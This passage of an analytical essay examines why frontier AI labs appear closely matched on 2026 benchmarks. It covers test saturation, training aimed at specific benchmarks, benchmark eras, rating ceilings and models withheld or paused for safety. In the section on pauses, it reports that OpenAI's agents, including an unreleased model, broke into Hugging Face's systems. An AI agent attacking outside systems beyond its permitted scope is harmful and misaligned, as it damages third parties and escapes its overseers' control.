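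A lab can go further and train for a specific test. SemiAnalysis says developers can easily raise their scores on a public benchmark by building training environments that closely resemble its tasks. They don't need to cheat by using the actual questions. The model does get better at those tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to other work.

Every lab has a reason to train for the tests, but doing so helps followers more, partly because of saturation. In the earlier example, suppose training for the easy test adds one unit of ability on its questions. A follower with an ability of 0.5 would go from 62% to 82%, while a leader with an ability of 3 would go from 95% to 98%, so the gap would shrink from 33 points to 16. Followers may also be more willing to use their limited computing power on well-known tests, because a good score brings in customers who have never heard of the lab.

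Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an example. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of every American model, but on Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 29 points below GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs both tests with the same harness, and in both a model passes a task only if it passes every check. The main difference is that Terminal-Bench 4.0 mostly covers software and computer administration, while Terminal-Bench-Science covers scientific research.

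Moonshot could have trained specifically for tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, which earlier versions of the test had made popular. Or it could have built a model that is excellent at software and weaker at science, as its CritPt score would also suggest. Training for tests probably inflates followers' scores more than leaders', but nobody has measured by how much.

### Every benchmark has an era

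SemiAnalysis thinks it's a mistake to compare models from different years on one set of tests. People design a benchmark to distinguish the models of their time. Labs then raise their scores on it until it saturates, people lose interest, and new benchmarks replace it. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agents, and gives each its own tests.

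The comparison for the first era used school maths problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions, and scaled the results so that the best model on each test scored 100. In mid-2023, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 was 36 points behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 was 1.4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5.

But OpenAI had released o1-preview three months earlier. On the tests for the reasoning era, which include competition maths and Humanity's Last Exam, even DeepSeek's R1 started 12 points behind. A chart that kept using the first era's tests would have shown the labs drawing level when OpenAI had just moved ahead again.

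SemiAnalysis partly builds this result into its method. It starts each era with a closed model that was clearly better than what came before, so every era begins with a gap. It also chose the tests knowing which abilities had turned out to matter, and a lab that was ahead on something nobody tested wouldn't get an era of its own. Even so, the argument explains why a follower can match the leaders on every established benchmark and still be behind: the benchmarks mostly measure what the leaders were good at a year ago.

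### Scales without a maximum

The best objection to this explanation is that the leading models also score close together on the ECI and the Arena's overall board, whose scales have no maximum. On datamager's scale, which also has no maximum, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 1,846 points in summer 2026 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,900. That is the smallest gap between open-weight and closed models since the chart began in 2023. It equals between five and nine weeks of progress, depending on which of datamager's two rates is used.

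But a scale without a maximum doesn't help much if the tests behind it are saturated. Suppose a model's measured score could be off by two percentage points either way. On the middle test in the earlier example, the weaker model's ability could then be anywhere in a range of 0.2 units. On the easy test, the range is 0.9 units, almost the whole difference between the two models. datamager's scale is based on Artificial Analysis' tests, only two of which were hard enough for the best models at the time.

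Mistakes in a test's answer key can make models look even closer in ability. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, the two models' scores on the easy test fall to about 91% and 94%. A statistical model that doesn't account for the mistakes would put their abilities only 0.4 units apart instead of 1. Epoch AI corrected for this kind of limit on WeirdML V2 in its study of acceleration, but it needed to know the highest possible score to do so.

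The ECI should suffer less from saturation because it combines dozens of benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that the harder ones are more informative about general capability. But each model has been tested on only some of them. In a collection of models on aidanvyas's personal site, each ECI score is based on 4 to 21 benchmarks, with a median of 8. If half of a model's eight benchmarks are saturated, its score depends mostly on the other four. This helps explain why the 90% interval for Kimi K3 was five points wide, which is about four months of progress at the frontier.

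### What voters can notice

Arena ratings have no maximum, but there is a practical limit to how far one model can lead another. When both models answer a question well, people choose based on style or almost at random. Suppose one model is visibly better in 10% of conversations and wins all of those votes, while the rest split evenly. It would win 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 35 rating points. Getting even better in those conversations would not increase its lead. The lead would grow only if people asked harder questions or became better at judging the answers.

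This is probably why models that are far apart on the ECI can score about the same on the Arena's overall board, and why the labs are further apart on the boards for front-end work and agents, where users can see whether the website or the result of the task works.

People may also notice more if they have a good answer to compare with. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to rate ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert-approved answers. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. On the study's scale, Claude's and Gemini's answers differed from the expert-approved ones by 47% and 49%, while the other eight models' answers differed by 78% to 81%.

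Two models stood out, and the other eight were too close to tell apart. But the study measured how closely an answer matched one reference, and a good answer can differ from it. The eight also had average ratings below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they may look alike partly because ratings couldn't go much lower. The study is therefore weak evidence about which models are better, though it suggests that the way people judge answers can create or remove a cluster.

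### What the ECI had already shown

The ECI doesn't contradict the October results. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at 8 ECI points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a test of suitable difficulty, that gap should produce a difference of about 16 percentage points if the test has a gentle slope, like WeirdML, and about 40 if it has a steep one, like ARC-AGI. On the new tests where both scores are known, Kimi K3.1 Pro was between 16 and 31 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

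The three-point gap on the old Artificial Analysis index therefore probably understated the leaders' advantage, and the ECI had shown a larger gap for most of the year. This evidence suggests that measurement explains much of why the followers seemed to be close behind the leaders in mid-2026.

It explains much less about the leaders. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both scored about 174 on the ECI. If their scores are as uncertain as Kimi K3's, by around two and a half points either way, one lab could be two months ahead without the scores showing it. A much longer lead would be hard to reconcile with the ECI and the two harder versions of the Artificial Analysis index, unless one lab was far ahead at something none of the tests measure or had a better unreleased model.

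## How release decisions shape the chart

A frontier chart shows when labs released their models, which can be months after they built them. Labs also choose how often to release and what to keep to themselves. These decisions can move the public scores closer together or further apart without any change in what the labs can do.

### More releases, but not more records

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven labs. The average interval between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

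These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a flagship. *Plotting AI model release cadence* lists 24 major releases from Anthropic and OpenAI between early 2023 and mid-2026. iFeng's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) cites a count of 42 from the launch of ChatGPT to September 2026, and the longer period explains only a small part of the difference.

Many new releases are cheaper or smaller versions of existing flagships. Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), an Arabic version of a Fast Company article, reports that Anthropic went from a release every 46 days in the first half of 2026 to one every 26 days in the second, while OpenAI slowed slightly. But the time between all-new flagships hardly changed at either lab. In Artificial Analysis' catalogue, the investor Tunguz found no upward trend in releases since November 2025. The best score rose by three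 points or more about every three and a half months.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* reports an average gap between record-setting models of 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 days a year later and 28 days in July 2026. Each average covers five records, so the 2024 figure probably includes the year GPT-4 spent in first place. Releases became several times more frequent between early 2024 and June 2026, but most of the additional models never took the lead on the ECI, and the typical stay at the top didn't get shorter.

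### How long a small lead lasts

The ECI frontier rises by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. If a lab moves two points ahead and its rivals keep to that trend, its lead lasts 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 months, or about seven weeks.

The median stay at the top that Epoch AI found is also seven weeks. The frontier rose from 126.2 points with GPT-4 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in 17 steps, averaging 2.1 points each. Steady progress in steps of that size is enough to produce short stays at the top, so short stays aren't evidence that competition became fiercer.

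Smaller improvements per release would shorten each stay at the top further. Suppose two labs both improve by 1.25 points a month and take turns releasing models at even intervals. The table shows how the chart would look if the labs were always equally good, and if one were always a month behind.

| Each lab releases every | Equal labs: time in first place | Equal labs: lead after a release | Lab that is a month behind |
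|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 2.5 points | Leads half the time |
| 2 months | 1 month | 1.25 points | Ties at best |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 0.6 points | Never leads |

If equal labs release models four times as often but are otherwise unchanged, the lead changes four times as often and the visible gap shrinks to a quarter of its size.

When one lab is stronger than the others, however, frequent releases help it keep the lead, because a weaker lab can take first place only when the stronger lab's public model is old enough to be beaten. Google's two spells in first place on the ECI, which lasted 16 and 23 days, may have come from releasing at such times.

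### Launches on the same day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, according to Nueva Región's *En 2025 la IA parecía haberse topado contra un muro de progreso*. The two companies again released models on the same day on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Earlier that month, three launches took place in two days, and one model lost its lead after five hours, according to TMTPost's *模型发布当天就过时* (2026).

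The launch days shared by Anthropic and OpenAI are probably more than coincidence. iFeng counts eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the first 265 days of the year, which included about 189 weekdays. If the labs had picked weekdays at random, we would expect 8 × 6 / 189, or about 0.25, shared launch days. The chance of two or more would be only about 3%.

Labs may also launch models at the same time without reacting to each other. Four Chinese labs released flagship models in the week before the Spring Festival, and any company would want to finish its work before the holiday. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told Fast Company that labs time releases to protect market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public.

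Labs do compete over when they release models, but this timing barely affects the gaps between their scores. Launching a week earlier shifts a lab's line on the chart by a week's progress, or about 0.3 ECI points. That can decide which lab leads on a given day, but it can't explain why the labs are close enough for a week to matter.

### The models held back in 2026

Holding a model back can have a larger effect. If two labs improve at the same speed, the gap on the chart is:

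public gap = internal gap − 1.25 × (months the leader waits − months the follower waits)

A lab that is five points ahead of its rival but holds its models back four months longer will look level on the chart. If both labs wait equally long, the chart shows the correct gap between them, although both have better models than it shows.

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, as Claw Times reports. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* bases the estimate in its title on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Todd is more cautious in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, arguing that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may simply have caught up, or that it may have used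 an unusually large amount of computing power once.

The public chart did not include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld out of caution. According to a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic did release, stayed on the company's old trend line. On 23 April, OpenAI's best public model was 5.8 ECI points ahead of Anthropic's. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, was almost level with that OpenAI model. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, the two labs were already nearly level in April, and withholding it made them look further apart.

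OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar effect in the other direction. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model and expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and said the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September, but eight days later, with Astra on the index, they were tied.

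When OpenAI released Astra, it at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, comes from a version with special access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider's cyber test of the ordinary version would therefore partly measure refusals. A staged release can hide a model's lead in one field without changing its scores in others.

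OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the launch in September because the model did worse than Astra in safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Without public scores for GPT-6.1, we can't tell whether it would have put OpenAI in front in October.

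With Mythos and Astra, the lab that held a model back had the lower public score, so the leaders looked further apart than they were. But holding back these models made the labs behind them look closer to the leaders than they were. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three index points of the top in July, when compared with the best models Anthropic and OpenAI had released. OpenAI was testing Astra only three weeks later, so Moonshot was probably further behind the frontier than its score suggested.

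### How far ahead the unreleased models are

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, gives the best outside view of a lab's internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it ran for 11 weeks and covered three unreleased models, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. METR also lists an Anthropic model from 2022 that was never released, so unreleased models predate the frontier chart.

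Including these models changes the trend. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

The model that finished training in July was still unreleased when METR published at least three months later. Three months of progress is about four ECI points at the usual pace, or nearly eight at twice that pace. This is only a rough guide to Anthropic's internal lead over its own public models, because a lab still has to test a model after training it. Some of that progress may have reached the public soon afterwards. Globaia asks whether the jump in the frontier that November was a one-off. The jump could partly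 be the result of Anthropic releasing several months of improvements at once.

OpenAI published different evidence on 22 November. It measured its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. A lower score means a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. Parekh read the scores from OpenAI's chart as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, the September flagship, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The gap between the unreleased model and GPT-6.2 was therefore larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6.

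Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft then measured its own MAI-2 Base on the same sample and got 0.819. The two companies split text into tokens in the same way, so these scores are directly comparable. Microsoft was about 0.06 behind OpenAI's best public model and 0.09 behind OpenAI's best internal one, so the real gap was about 50% larger than the public one.

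That comparison covers only the first stage of training, before a model learns to reason at length, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. There is no equivalent comparison between the top labs. METR's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI's figures for itself are on scales that can't be converted into each other. Labs normally treat such numbers as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

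Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of its report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders therefore know that both leaders have better models than they sell, but can't tell which is ahead internally or by how much.

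### Did the pauses let others catch up?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, which it used to add monitoring and better isolate its test environments (Fortune, 2026). It paused a large reinforcement-learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. The company also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

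In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared that August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. If the leaders had slowed down and the others hadn't, restraint rather than competition would have narrowed the gaps.

These amounts are small, though, compared with the 5.2 points that separated the third lab from the leader in mid-August. Two weeks of lost progress amounts to about 0.6 ECI points. Even if all of OpenAI's research had stopped from the beginning of July until 28 August, which it didn't, OpenAI would have lost about two and a half points.

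The timing of events is a bigger problem for this explanation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Meta and Z AI had also come within ten points of the leader on its index since early June. The models behind these gains were largely finished before a pause in July could have helped their developers. Anthropic also kept finishing new models throughout the period, releasing Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

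The followers didn't gain ground afterwards either. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both at about 174 on the ECI, more than five points above the trend from September, and Moonshot had fallen well behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The pauses may have stopped the leaders from getting further ahead, but there is no sign that they caused the clustering.

Release decisions could have affected the order at the top. Anthropic was only 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI on the ECI in mid-August, about what OpenAI would have lost in a two-week pause. The delay to Astra probably mattered more, since that model brought OpenAI level on the other index as soon as it came out.

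The motives are also uncertain. Siegler mentions the suspicion that labs were short of computing power or wanted to control their spending before going public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, but the company wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to Zvi.

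### How long a lab can wait

Competition limits how much labs can distort the chart by withholding models, because a lab that delays a release loses customers. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts software for developers. Models there have a half-life of about six weeks, and most of the traffic goes to models less than two months old. A lab that withheld its best model for six months would probably lose many of these customers to its rivals.

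Labs react when a rival moves ahead. OpenAI went into a "Code Red" in December 2025 in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025). About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a restricted cyber model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber, though it didn't intend the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The delays of 2026 were short. Astra came out less than four weeks after OpenAI's warning in August, and Fable 5 came out about two months after Mythos Preview was announced. At the ECI's usual pace, a delay of one or two months keeps 1 to 2.5 points of progress off the chart. That is enough to change which lab is first, but not enough to make a lab a year behind look like a leader.

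But competition can also be a reason to wait. Other labs can't distil a model they have no access to, and the lab that built it can still use it for research. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These self-reports are unreliable, but a lab that believed them would expect to gain a lot from an unreleased model even while it earned nothing from customers. If followers have to wait for a public release before they can copy a model, each month of delay adds a month to their real lag, while the lag on the chart stays the same.
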